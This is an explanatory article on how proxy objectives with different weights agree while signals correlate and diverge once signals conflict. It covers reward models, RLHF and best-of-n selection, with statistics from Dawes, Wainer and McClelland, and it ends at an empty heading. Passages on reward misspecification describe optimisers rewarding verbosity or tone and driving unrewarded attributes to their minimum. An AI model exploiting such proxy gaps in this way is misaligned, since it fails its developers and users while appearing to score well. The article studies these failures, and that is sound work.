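# Why proxy objectives that agree in training diverge once correlated signals come apart

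## Weighted scores, proxy objectives and learned rewards

A proxy objective is a scoring rule that people optimise in place of the one they care about, usually because the real one is hard to measure or write down. For example, universities admit students on test scores and grades, and AI developers train language models against a learned score for response quality. A proxy can match the real objective almost perfectly on the examples available when it is built and still lead to different choices later. This can happen even when both objectives use the same features and differ only in how they weight them, because the difference stays hidden while the features rise and fall together.

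Suppose the developers of a language model care about two features of its responses, truthfulness (X) and instruction-following (Y), which is how closely a response keeps to the user's request. They want the model to score well on 2X + Y, their true objective, but training optimises a proxy objective, X + 2Y. The five invented training responses below are rated from 1 to 5 on both features.

| Response | X | Y | True score, 2X + Y | Proxy score, X + 2Y |
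|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

The five responses form ten pairs, and the two scores order every pair the same way except D and E. Someone who checked the proxy against the true objective on this data would find 90% agreement and might well attribute the one disagreement to noise.

Suppose the model later produces three responses with ratings of (5, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 5), truthfulness first. The true scores are 12, 11 and 9, while the proxy scores are 9, 10 and 12, so the proxy reverses the true ranking. The formulas are the same as before, but the truthful responses no longer tend to be the ones that follow instructions, as they were in the training set.

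### Signals, weights and covariance

A signal is any measurable feature of an option, such as a test score or a response's truthfulness. Statisticians also say cue, predictor or attribute. A weighted score multiplies each signal by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

Only the ratios between positive weights affect the ranking, so 4X + 2Y orders every set of responses exactly as 2X + Y does. The ratio sets how much of one signal a response can lose for each point it gains on another before its score falls. One extra point of truthfulness makes up for two lost points of instruction-following under 2X + Y, but only half a point under X + 2Y. These rates differ by a factor of four, which is a large disagreement given that it showed up in only one training pair out of ten.

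Weights mean little unless the signals share a scale. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Dawes (1979) compares two applicants to graduate school. One has a Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score of 750 and a grade point average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Viable applicants had GRE scores from 500 to 800 and averages from 3.0 to 4.0. If the raw numbers are added, the first applicant wins by 753.3 to 683.7, and grades contribute almost nothing. If each range is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second applicant wins by 1.30 to 1.13.

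The usual remedy is to standardise each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean. In the table above, X has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a rating of 5 becomes 1.41 and a rating of 2 becomes −0.71. Y has the same mean and standard deviation, so standardising doesn't change the rankings there. Equal weights, also called unit weights, give every standardised signal the same weight. Dawes calls weights proper when they are chosen to predict some outcome as well as possible, as in regression. Improper weights are chosen in other ways, such as by intuition, at random or by weighting everything equally.

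Covariance measures whether two signals move together. It is calculated by multiplying each response's difference from the mean on X by its difference from the mean on Y, then averaging the products. For the five training responses, that gives (4 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.8. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.9 here. Among the three later responses, the correlation is −1 because each one-point increase in truthfulness comes with exactly a one-point decrease in instruction-following.

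The covariance matrix, Sigma (Σ), collects these numbers in one table. Its diagonal entries are the signals' variances (their squared standard deviations), and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of signals.

| Σ, training responses | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Y | 1.8 | 2.0 |

For the later responses, the off-diagonal entries are negative, about −1.56. This kind of difference between the training examples and later ones is a distribution shift.

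*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 language models, with scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It defines a truthful response as one that stays grounded in the instructions and real-world knowledge and doesn't contradict itself. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses two of these ratings to define a true reward of one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. It reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two ratings across the whole dataset, compared with 0.9 in the toy table.

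### What makes a score a proxy

Nobody can compute the true objective for an open-ended conversation, so developers optimise a proxy they can compute. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering. X + 2Y is therefore misspecified, even though it swaps only D and E. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true score minus the proxy score. For weighted scores, the ordering is the better guide because the gap depends on units. Doubling every proxy score changes the gap almost everywhere but doesn't change the ranking.

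Sometimes a designer sets the proxy's weights by hand. Cui and colleagues trained one version of their scoring model on the plain average of the four ratings, which gives each rating the same weight. More often, a model learns the weights from people's choices.

### Learning a reward from pairs

Developers train a reward model to score responses, using human choices between responses or, in some datasets such as UltraFeedback, another AI system's judgements. They typically start from a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Each training example contains a prompt, the response a labeller chose and the response the labeller rejected.

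To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each option has an underlying strength and that observed choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Responses E and D in the table have true scores of 14 and 13, a difference of 1, so labellers whose choices follow the true objective in this noisy way would pick E over D with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The proxy scores for E and D are 13 and 14, which give a probability of about 0.27.

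Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each choice. If the labeller picked E, the loss on this pair is 0.31 for a model that scores E at 14 and the other response at 13, and 1.31 for a model that reverses those scores.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a model can even add a different constant for every prompt without affecting its fit. A reward of 14 therefore has no meaning by itself. The size of a difference does affect the prediction. Scores of 4X + 2Y rank responses in the same order as 2X + Y, but they put E ahead of D by 2 points instead of 1, which raises the predicted share of choices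 for E from 73% to 88%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give their reward models only text and choices, withholding the two ratings, so the models are never told what X and Y are. Saying that a reward model puts a weight of 1 on truthfulness and 2 on instruction-following describes how its scores behave, because the model has no setting that lists these weights. The description is also an approximation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, where the ideal amount differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so no fixed weight suits both. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grants that preference modelling at best compresses a many-sided reward into one number. Weighted sums are still the simplest setting in which the effect of a wrong tradeoff is easy to calculate.

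### Using the learned score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. If the proxy scores the three later responses from the opening example, best-of-3 selection returns the one with ratings (2, 5). Its true score is 9, although another of the three has a true score of 12.

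Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the language model. Lambert describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last step the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard aim is to maximise

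average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the model that training began with. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving a response and the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and log 2, about 0.69, if the policy always produces one response that the starting model produced half the time. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

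Best-of-n selection has no explicit penalty, but it also moves the output away from the starting model, and researchers measure this shift in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. With either method, the reward model has to score responses that are further from those it was trained on.

The reward model's scores are a proxy for the labellers' judgements, which are made in a controlled setting and are themselves a proxy for what Lambert calls "the desires of downstream users". Either proxy can introduce a wrong tradeoff.

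### Wrong weights, unvalued signals and missing signals

A proxy can diverge from the true objective for several reasons, and it helps to express them all as weights on one list of signals. We can add response length to the running example as a third signal and assume that nobody values it for its own sake.

| Scoring | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 2 | 1 | 0 |
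| Proxy with wrong weights | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy that credits an unvalued signal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy with a missing signal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term "misweighting" for cases where the proxy includes everything the true reward does but gives some of it too much or too little weight. In their example, the true reward for a traffic controller combines commute time with acceleration, which matters for carbon emissions, and the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. Their other categories don't match the table neatly. One covers proxies that measure the same concept differently, such as using average vehicle speed in place of commute time. The speed proxy gives no weight to commute time, which people value, and rewards average speed, which they value only as a stand-in. Pan and colleagues put a pandemic-policy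 proxy that ignores political cost in the same category, though it is more simply described as missing a signal.

Credit for an unvalued signal has a compact formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable a response truly is, s is a spurious feature that earned reward in the preference data, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward aligns with acceptability. Let α be 0.8. A response with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74. A worse response with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76 and comes out ahead. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that can play the part of s.

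Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that increases with some of the attributes people value and omits the rest. They prove that if optimisation of such a proxy settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimiser has moved resources from it to the attributes the proxy rewards. The theorem doesn't cover X + 2Y, which gives some credit for everything the developers value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a similar objection from Neth, who argues that proxies sensitive to every attribute, but simpler than human values, also deserve study. The discussion from here on is mainly about proxies that put the wrong weights on valued signals and proxies that credit a signal nobody values.

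## Why different weights agree when signals rise together

How closely two weighted scores agree depends on the correlation between their signals as well as on the weights. For 2X + Y and X + 2Y, the relationship takes only a few lines to derive. Standardise X and Y so that each has a variance of 1, and call the correlation between them r. Multiplying out the two scores gives their covariance:

(2 × 1) + (2 × 2)r + (1 × 1)r + (1 × 2) = 4 + 5r

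Both scores have a variance of 4 + 1 + 4r, or 5 + 4r. The product of their standard deviations is therefore also 5 + 4r, and dividing the covariance by it gives

correlation between the scores = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

| Correlation between signals, r | Correlation between scores | Pairs the scores order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 5% |
| 0.63 | 0.951 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |

The last column assumes normally distributed signals. The first row uses the same r as the five invented training responses, whose true and proxy scores do correlate at 0.988. The second uses the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback. Dawes gives the figure in the third row, 0.80, for uncorrelated signals. So even when the signals are unrelated, two scores whose tradeoffs differ by a factor of four rank about four out of five pairs the same way.

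The reason is easier to see if each score is split into two parts:

2X + Y = 1.5(X + Y) + 0.5(X − Y)

X + 2Y = 1.5(X + Y) − 0.5(X − Y)

The first part is identical in both scores, and the second differs only in its sign. When the correlation r is 0.9, the first part has a variance of 8.55 and the second a variance of 0.05. The scores can disagree only about responses that are unusually good on one signal compared with the other, and strongly correlated signals produce few of those. When r is 0, the variances are 4.5 and 0.5, so the second part makes up a tenth of the total.

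McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the general formula for the correlation between two scores that weight the same two signals differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a true reward from one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. If the ratings are standardised and correlate at 0.63, the formula gives a correlation of 0.89 between this reward and a proxy with the two weights swapped. With uncorrelated ratings, the correlation would be 0.60. Equal weights are a milder error because they lie between the true weights and the swapped ones. McClelland calculates that when one true weight is three times the other and the signals are uncorrelated, an equally weighted score still correlates with the true one at 0.89. When one true weight is five times the other, the correlation is 0.83.

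### Many signals

Different weightings usually agree more as signals are added. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, studied how to combine mental test scores when there is no outcome to fit the weights to. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) summarises the theorem as showing that virtually any weighting of a large enough set of positively correlated signals gives the same predictions, as long as every signal points in the right direction.

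Suppose every pair of signals correlates at 0.3. One score gives a weight of 2 to half the signals and 1 to the rest, and a second score does the reverse. The two scores correlate at 0.89 with two signals, 0.96 with ten, and 0.99 with fifty. The variance of a score over fifty signals has 50 terms for the signals' own variances and 2,450 for the covariances between them. Each covariance term is smaller, but together they make up most of the variance. Their total depends mainly on the sum of the weights, which is the same for both scores.

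*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies the theorem to selection from the top of a ranking, such as hiring the highest scorers, and concludes that weights don't matter there because the rank order stays almost constant. But even a small change in order can change which option ranks first. The true and proxy scores for the five training responses correlate at 0.988, yet they rank the top two, D and E, in opposite orders. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses one point out of 14. More generally, if the two scores are jointly normal and correlate at 0.95, picking the best of several responses by the proxy gives 95% of the improvement expected from picking by the true objective.

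Wilks's result describes typical weights, and it doesn't rule out extreme ones. For those, McClelland credits Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) with a lower bound on the agreement between an equally weighted score and any other score with positive weights. If there are k standardised signals and every pair has the same correlation r, then

squared correlation ≥ (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The worst case is a score that puts all its weight on one signal. That signal's covariance with the sum of all k signals is 1 + (k − 1)r, and the sum's variance is k times that. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the bound.

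For four signals that all correlate at 0.5, the bound on the squared correlation is (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625, so the correlation with the equally weighted score can't fall below 0.79. The correlation is higher when the weights are less extreme. For example, it is 0.96 for weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The bound falls as k grows because each extra signal makes a score that ignores it less representative of the whole set. This is consistent with Wilks's theorem, since two scores that both spread their weight widely do become more alike as signals are added. The bound applies only when one of the two scores is equally weighted. If a true objective counted only one signal and its proxy counted only another, their correlation would be r, however many other signals there were.

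Many signals can also behave like a few if they come in clusters. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a linear composite of predictor items to differential item weighting*, estimates how closely weighted and equally weighted scores agree for 20 signals when the variance of the weights is less than half the square of their average. The squared correlation between the two scores should usually exceed 0.92 if the signals have an average correlation of 0.2, and 0.96 if the average is 0.4. These estimates are reliable when one common factor dominates the signals. When a second factor is nearly as strong, Rozeboom shows that an unlucky choice of weights that are just as uneven can lower the squared correlation to about 0.67.

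In a hypothetical case, a response is rated on ten measures of accuracy and ten of style. Measures within each group correlate at 0.8, and measures from different groups correlate at 0.1. One score gives the accuracy measures twice the weight of the style measures, and another does the reverse. Although all 20 signals are positively correlated, the two scores correlate at only 0.84. If every pair of signals had the same average correlation, about 0.43, the scores would correlate at 0.99. They agree less in the clustered case because the 20 signals act much like two weakly related signals measured ten times each.

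### Random weights and expert judges

The best-known evidence that weights often matter little came from research on expert judgement. Psychologists had found that a linear model fitted to an expert's predictions usually predicted the outcome better than the expert did. Dawes at first thought the model captured valid principles that the expert applied inconsistently. To test this, he had a research assistant build models with random weights, as he reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

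The assistant kept the direction of each signal, so that higher values always counted towards the outcome. Each weight was the absolute value of a random draw from a standard normal distribution, applied to a standardised signal. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each prediction task, and Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. Dawes's 1979 article lists five studies:

- **Psychiatric diagnosis:** 29 clinical psychologists predicted whether 861 patients would receive a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire.
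- **Illinois grades, Illinois judges:** 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from 10 variables, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings.
- **Illinois grades, Oregon judges:** 41 graduate students in Oregon made the same predictions about the same 90 students.
- **Oregon admissions:** Faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The predictors were GRE score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college.
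- **Ellipses:** Participants in a laboratory estimated the values that experimenters had assigned to drawn ellipses, based on size, eccentricity and greyness.

The table gives each method's validity, meaning the correlation between its predictions and the outcome. The figures for the judges and the random weights are averages. Cross-validated regression fits its weights on one group of cases and tests them on another. The last column gives the validity of the best possible weights for the sample, which have an advantage because they are fitted to all of its outcomes.

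| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best weights in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon admissions | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not listed | 0.97 |

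Random weights matched or beat the average judge in every study. The models fitted to the judges had validities of 0.31, 0.50, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.89, and random weights did about as well. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond the choice of signals and their directions, except perhaps in the ellipse task.

Equal weights did better than the average random model every time, and Dawes explains why mathematically. Averaging all the random models produces an equally weighted score. The models' differences in emphasis cancel out, while the part that predicts the outcome remains, so the averaged score has a higher validity than the random models have on average.

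The two Illinois rows use the same students and outcomes, so the table has only four independent sets of outcomes. The ellipse task is useful because the experimenters' true objective, ij + jk + ik, isn't a weighted sum of i, j and k, the values on the three dimensions. Equal weights still reached 0.97, since raising any one dimension raises the true objective.

In the Oregon admissions case, the admissions committee's ratings had a validity of 0.19, against 0.38 for regression and 0.48 for adding the three standardised predictors. But the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's figure. With 23 students, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56. The comparison between equal weights and regression is based on more data.

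### A flat optimum

Equal weights can predict well for two reasons. First, scores with quite different weights make similar predictions, so even someone who knows the best weights may gain little by using them. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". Second, the best weights are hard to estimate from a small sample, so regression weights can end up further from them than equal weights, which are set without using the outcomes.

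The Oregon figures show both effects. The best weights in the sample had a validity of 0.54. Replacing them with equal weights lowered validity by 0.06, which is the loss from having the wrong weights. Estimating weights on half the students and applying them to others lowered it by 0.16.

When a single standardised signal predicts a standardised outcome, using the wrong coefficient adds the square of the mistake to the unexplained variance, so prediction error is nearly flat around the correct coefficient. In Wainer's example, the correct coefficient is 0.9, and any coefficient between 0.8 and 1.0 adds at most 0.1², or 1% of the outcome's variance. In Dawes's 1972 example, the correct coefficient is 0.71, which leaves about half the variance unexplained. A mistake of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the unexplained variance, an increase of a little under a fifth.

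Wainer extended this to several signals in what he called the equal weights theorem. Suppose k uncorrelated, standardised signals have true coefficients spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated that replacing all the coefficients with 0.5 would give an expected loss of less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, or about 2% for two signals. He concluded that predictions very rarely need unequal weights, even if the sample is large or the true weights are known.

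The theorem has mistakes, and Rozeboom notes that Laughlin published a correction in 1978. One mistake is that Wainer's proof integrates the squared coefficient errors but leaves out the probability density of the coefficients. Including it doubles the expected loss to k/48, or about 4% for two signals. Wainer also says that the loss is smaller when the signals are correlated. If the coefficient errors are independent and average zero, correlation doesn't change the expected loss, but it increases the variance that the score explains, so the loss becomes a smaller share of that variance.

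Rozeboom's own objection is that the theorem seldom applies. With uncorrelated signals, the squares of the coefficients add up to the share of the outcome's variance that the signals explain, so their sum can't exceed 1. The theorem assumes coefficients that average 0.5 and vary, so their squares average more than 0.25. Four such coefficients would explain more than 100% of the variance, so the theorem's assumptions can hold for at most three signals.

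These corrections weaken Wainer's sweeping conclusion more than they weaken the flat optimum. Rozeboom accepts the narrower claim that if a fairly large set of signals has at least modest correlations and a reasonable initial weighting, rounding the weights to a few simple values will almost always leave the score nearly unchanged. His example is rounding to whole numbers from −4 to 4, and he calls a second digit of precision "generally a waste of effort."

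The psychiatric study is a reason not to go further than that. Equal weights had a validity of 0.34 in that study, and the best weights had 0.46. Squaring those figures gives 12% and 21% of the variance explained, so equal weights explained only a little over half as much variance as the best weights.

### Small samples

That study was also the only one in which regression beat equal weights, and it had by far the most data, about 78 patients per signal. The Illinois study had nine students per signal. Its best in-sample weights had a validity of 0.69, but regression reached only 0.57 on new cases because it had fitted some noise. Wainer adds that a few unusual cases can pull regression weights away from their correct values. Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't depend on the outcomes.

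The two explanations imply different effects from adding data. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and regression gets closer to the best weights. The flatness of the optimum depends on the signals and the true weights, so a larger sample doesn't remove it.

Dawes suggested in 1979 that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it beats equal weights on new cases. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, calculated several kinds of weights from each sample, and tested them on the full dataset. The weights included regression coefficients, equal weights and correlation weights, which weight each signal by its correlation with the outcome. Dana and Dawes recommended against regression coefficients unless prediction error was extremely small by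 social-science standards or there were more than 100 observations per predictor.

A statistician's blog post, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), explains the result as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, meaning that more data doesn't correct them, but they don't vary from one sample to the next. With little data and a lot of noise, that stability can matter more than being right on average. The post also questions the simulations, partly because Dana and Dawes tested the weights on data that included the original samples. This overlap should, if anything, have helped regression, since its weights had been fitted to some of the test cases.

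*Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018), a Vanderbilt University doctoral dissertation that partly replicated the simulations, was a more direct challenge. Nelson restricted the simulated populations to a range he considered very plausible for the social sciences, and found that equal and correlation weights performed quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had described. He recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case that researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters relate to one another.

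The two studies differ on which populations researchers are likely to encounter, and a simulation alone can't settle that. Nelson's result makes 100 observations per predictor hard to defend as a general rule. It doesn't affect the calculation for 2X + Y and X + 2Y, which involves no estimation. Those scores correlate at 0.988 when r is 0.9, whether or not regression could have found better weights.

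### The conditions for agreement

All of these results require the weights to have the correct signs. Positive correlation between the signals makes a sign error worse. Suppose the true objective is 2X + Y and the proxy is X − 2Y, which penalises something people value. The correlation between the two scores is zero when the signals are uncorrelated, but −0.78 when r is 0.9, so the proxy then tends to give the worse response a higher score. Wainer recommends leaving out any signal whose direction is unknown. Dawes sets a slightly stronger condition, that higher values of a signal should predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. This would exclude a signal such as length if extra detail improves a short answer but makes a long one worse.

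The signals also need a common scale, as the earlier comparison of two graduate-school applicants showed. Dawes acknowledged in 1979 that he and Corrigan had not stated this clearly when they published their results for random weights.

Finally, the signals can't have substantial negative correlations. If two standardised signals have a correlation of zero or more, then by McClelland's formula an equally weighted score correlates at 0.71 or higher with any positively weighted one. With negative correlations, the agreement can fall below that level. McClelland argues that negative correlations are normal in real decisions, where getting more of one good thing usually means giving up some of another.

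## When equal or arbitrary weights stop working

The correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between the signals X and Y. The two scores agree much less when r is negative.

| Correlation between signals, r | Correlation between scores | Pairs the scores order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.9 | −0.36 | 62% |
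| −1 | −1 | 100% |

The last column again assumes normally distributed signals. The correlation between the scores drops by only 0.19 as r falls from 0.9 to 0, but by 0.80 as r falls from 0 to −0.8. The two scores share the part 1.5(X + Y) and differ in the sign of 0.5(X − Y). When r is −0.8, both parts have a variance of 0.9, so their contributions to the covariance cancel and the scores are uncorrelated. At lower values of r, the second part has the larger variance and the scores are negatively correlated.

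When the signals are normally distributed and r is −0.5, picking the best of several responses by the proxy gives half the possible improvement over a random pick. When r is −0.8, the proxy does no better than a random pick, and at −0.9 it does worse. The three later responses in the opening example had a correlation of −1, so the proxy reversed their order completely.

How much this matters depends on how often signals conflict. McClelland, who considered such conflict normal, agreed that the theorems favouring equal weights are mathematically correct but denied that they carry over from prediction to choice.

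### Predicting every option and choosing one

Regression is used to predict the outcome for every case, including the obviously good and bad ones, but someone making a decision only needs to find the best option. In McClelland's example, an admissions committee can choose an applicant with a GRE score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 over one with 400 and 2.5 without using weights, but it needs them to judge applicants who have high scores and low grades, or the reverse.

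The next step is to remove the options that can't win. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. Any score with positive weights ranks the dominating option higher, so the best option is always on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nothing dominates. Among the five training responses, D (4, 5) dominates A, B and C, so only D and E (5, 4) are on the frontier.

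If two frontier options differ on X, the one with more X must have less Y, or it would dominate the other. With two signals, ranking the frontier options by X therefore reverses their ranking by Y, however strongly the signals correlate in the whole population. The correlation is 0.9 across all the training responses and −1 on the frontier. D and E are also the only pair that the true and proxy scores rank differently.

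Objectives can also conflict before anyone removes the dominated options. For commuters who want a cheap and fast journey, for instance, the cheaper options usually take longer.

In 1973, a graduate student, David Seaver, tested the effect of the frontier in a simulation described in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979). Seaver took 1,000 options with five signals and gave the signals true weights of 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. He then measured how well other weights reproduced the true scores, first for all the options and then for the 100 on the frontier.

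| Weights | Correlation with true score, all options | Correlation with true score, frontier only |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| 1, 9, 25, 49, 81 | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Nine of the ten correlations between pairs of signals were negative on the frontier. Equal weights did much worse there, and weights in the reverse order tended to rank the worse options first. But the weights 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 did almost as well as before, even though they are much closer to equal than the true weights.

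### How negative the correlations become

McClelland's first theorem gives the agreement between any two scores over two standardised signals. If the true score is wX + (1 − w)Y and the estimated score is vX + (1 − v)Y, then

correlation = [1 − (w + v − 2wv)(1 − r)] / √{[1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)] × [1 − 2v(1 − v)(1 − r)]}

Setting w to 2/3 and v to 1/3 gives the formula for 2X + Y and X + 2Y. With equal weights, v is 1/2, and the result simplifies to

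squared correlation = (1 + r) / [2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r)]

As r approaches −1, the squared correlation approaches zero unless the true weights are also equal. Every gain in X then comes with an equal loss in Y, so X + Y is nearly the same for every option and can't separate them.

To find realistic values of r, McClelland used a family of curved frontiers, Xᵃ + Yᵃ = 1, with each signal running from 0 to 1. When a is 1, the frontier is a straight line and r is −1. A larger a bends the curve outwards, so an option can score well on both signals. He treated a = 8 as the upper limit because it allows an option that scores 0.92 on both, which leaves little trade-off between them. Below a = 1, the curve bends inwards and the best option is always at one end.

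Simulations with 5,000 options spread along each curve gave correlations of −0.93 for a = 2, −0.86 for a = 3 and −0.73 for a = 8. McClelland concluded that the correlation between two signals on a frontier is typically between −0.7 and −1. The curves are an assumption, but he found similar correlations in two real cases. The correlation was −0.87 between quality and low cost among eight nondominated cars, and −0.98 between two desirable properties of police ammunition.

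The curve with a = 2 is a quarter of a circle. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and r is −0.931, the formula gives a squared correlation of 0.124, so equal weights explain only 12.4% of the variance in the true scores. This figure depends a little on how the options are spread. McClelland's exact calculation assumes that X² is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the options are instead spaced evenly along the arc, the correlation is −0.92 and equal weights explain about 15%.

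On this frontier, once the larger true weight exceeds 0.58, a score that ignores the less important signal correlates better with the true score than an equally weighted score does. This contradicts the usual advice to include every relevant signal and not worry about the weights.

### What a wrong choice costs

Correlation compares whole sets of scores, but a decision maker gets only one option. McClelland therefore proposed a second measure:

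share of value kept = true score of the option chosen / true score of the best option

On the circular frontier with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a true score of 0.79. Equal weights lead to (0.71, 0.71), which has a true score of 0.71, or about 90% of the maximum. Reversing the weights leads to (0.32, 0.95), with a true score of 0.47, or 60%.

His second theorem extends the calculation to the other curves. For the same true weights, it gives these results:

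| Frontier | Value kept by equal weights | Value kept by reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1, severe tradeoff | 71% | 33% |
| a = 2, circular | 89% | 60% |
| a = 3 | 94% | 76% |
| a = 8, weak tradeoff | 98% | 92% |

On a nearly straight frontier, the best option is close to one end, and a small change in the weights around 50:50 can move it to the other end. For example, when a is 1.1 and the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, using equal weights loses 11%. On a strongly bent frontier, the options near the bend are good under any weighting.

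The percentages depend on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every true score leaves all the choices unchanged, but it raises the share kept on the circular frontier from 89% to 95% for equal weights, and from 60% to 82% for reversed weights. Comparing with a random pick avoids this problem. An option picked at random from evenly spaced points on the arc has an average true score of 0.64. Equal weights achieve a little under half of the possible improvement over that, and reversed weights do worse than the random pick.

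### How far apart the frontier options are

The frontier argument shows that different scores can rank different options first, but not that choosing the wrong one loses much. Choosing D over E loses one point, while the true scores of the training responses range from 3 to 14. Strongly correlated signals tend to produce a short frontier, whose options are all good and similar. McClelland's curves are based on a long frontier, where each signal covers its full range.

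In *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005) simulated choices among 21 options with six signals to find how many signals a consumer could ignore. They measured the loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst options, which avoids the problem with the starting point. They counted a loss below 10% as acceptable.

When every pair of signals correlated at 0.5, about 7 of the 21 options were on the frontier. Consumers could still choose by one or two signals and stay within the 10% limit. When every pair correlated at −0.11, about 20 of the options were on the frontier, and consumers who cared equally about all six signals had to use five of them.

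Fasolo and colleagues also used correlations between the features of real digital cameras from a shopping website. These correlations averaged zero because large positive and negative values cancelled out, but the results were close to those for the negatively correlated options. An average correlation of zero can therefore hide much conflict between features.

The positive correlation between test scores and grades among all applicants limits how much an admissions committee can lose by getting the weights wrong, although the two measures can still conflict on the frontier. McClelland's 1978 claim that the correlation is "only apparent" for the purposes of admission therefore goes too far.

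### More than two signals

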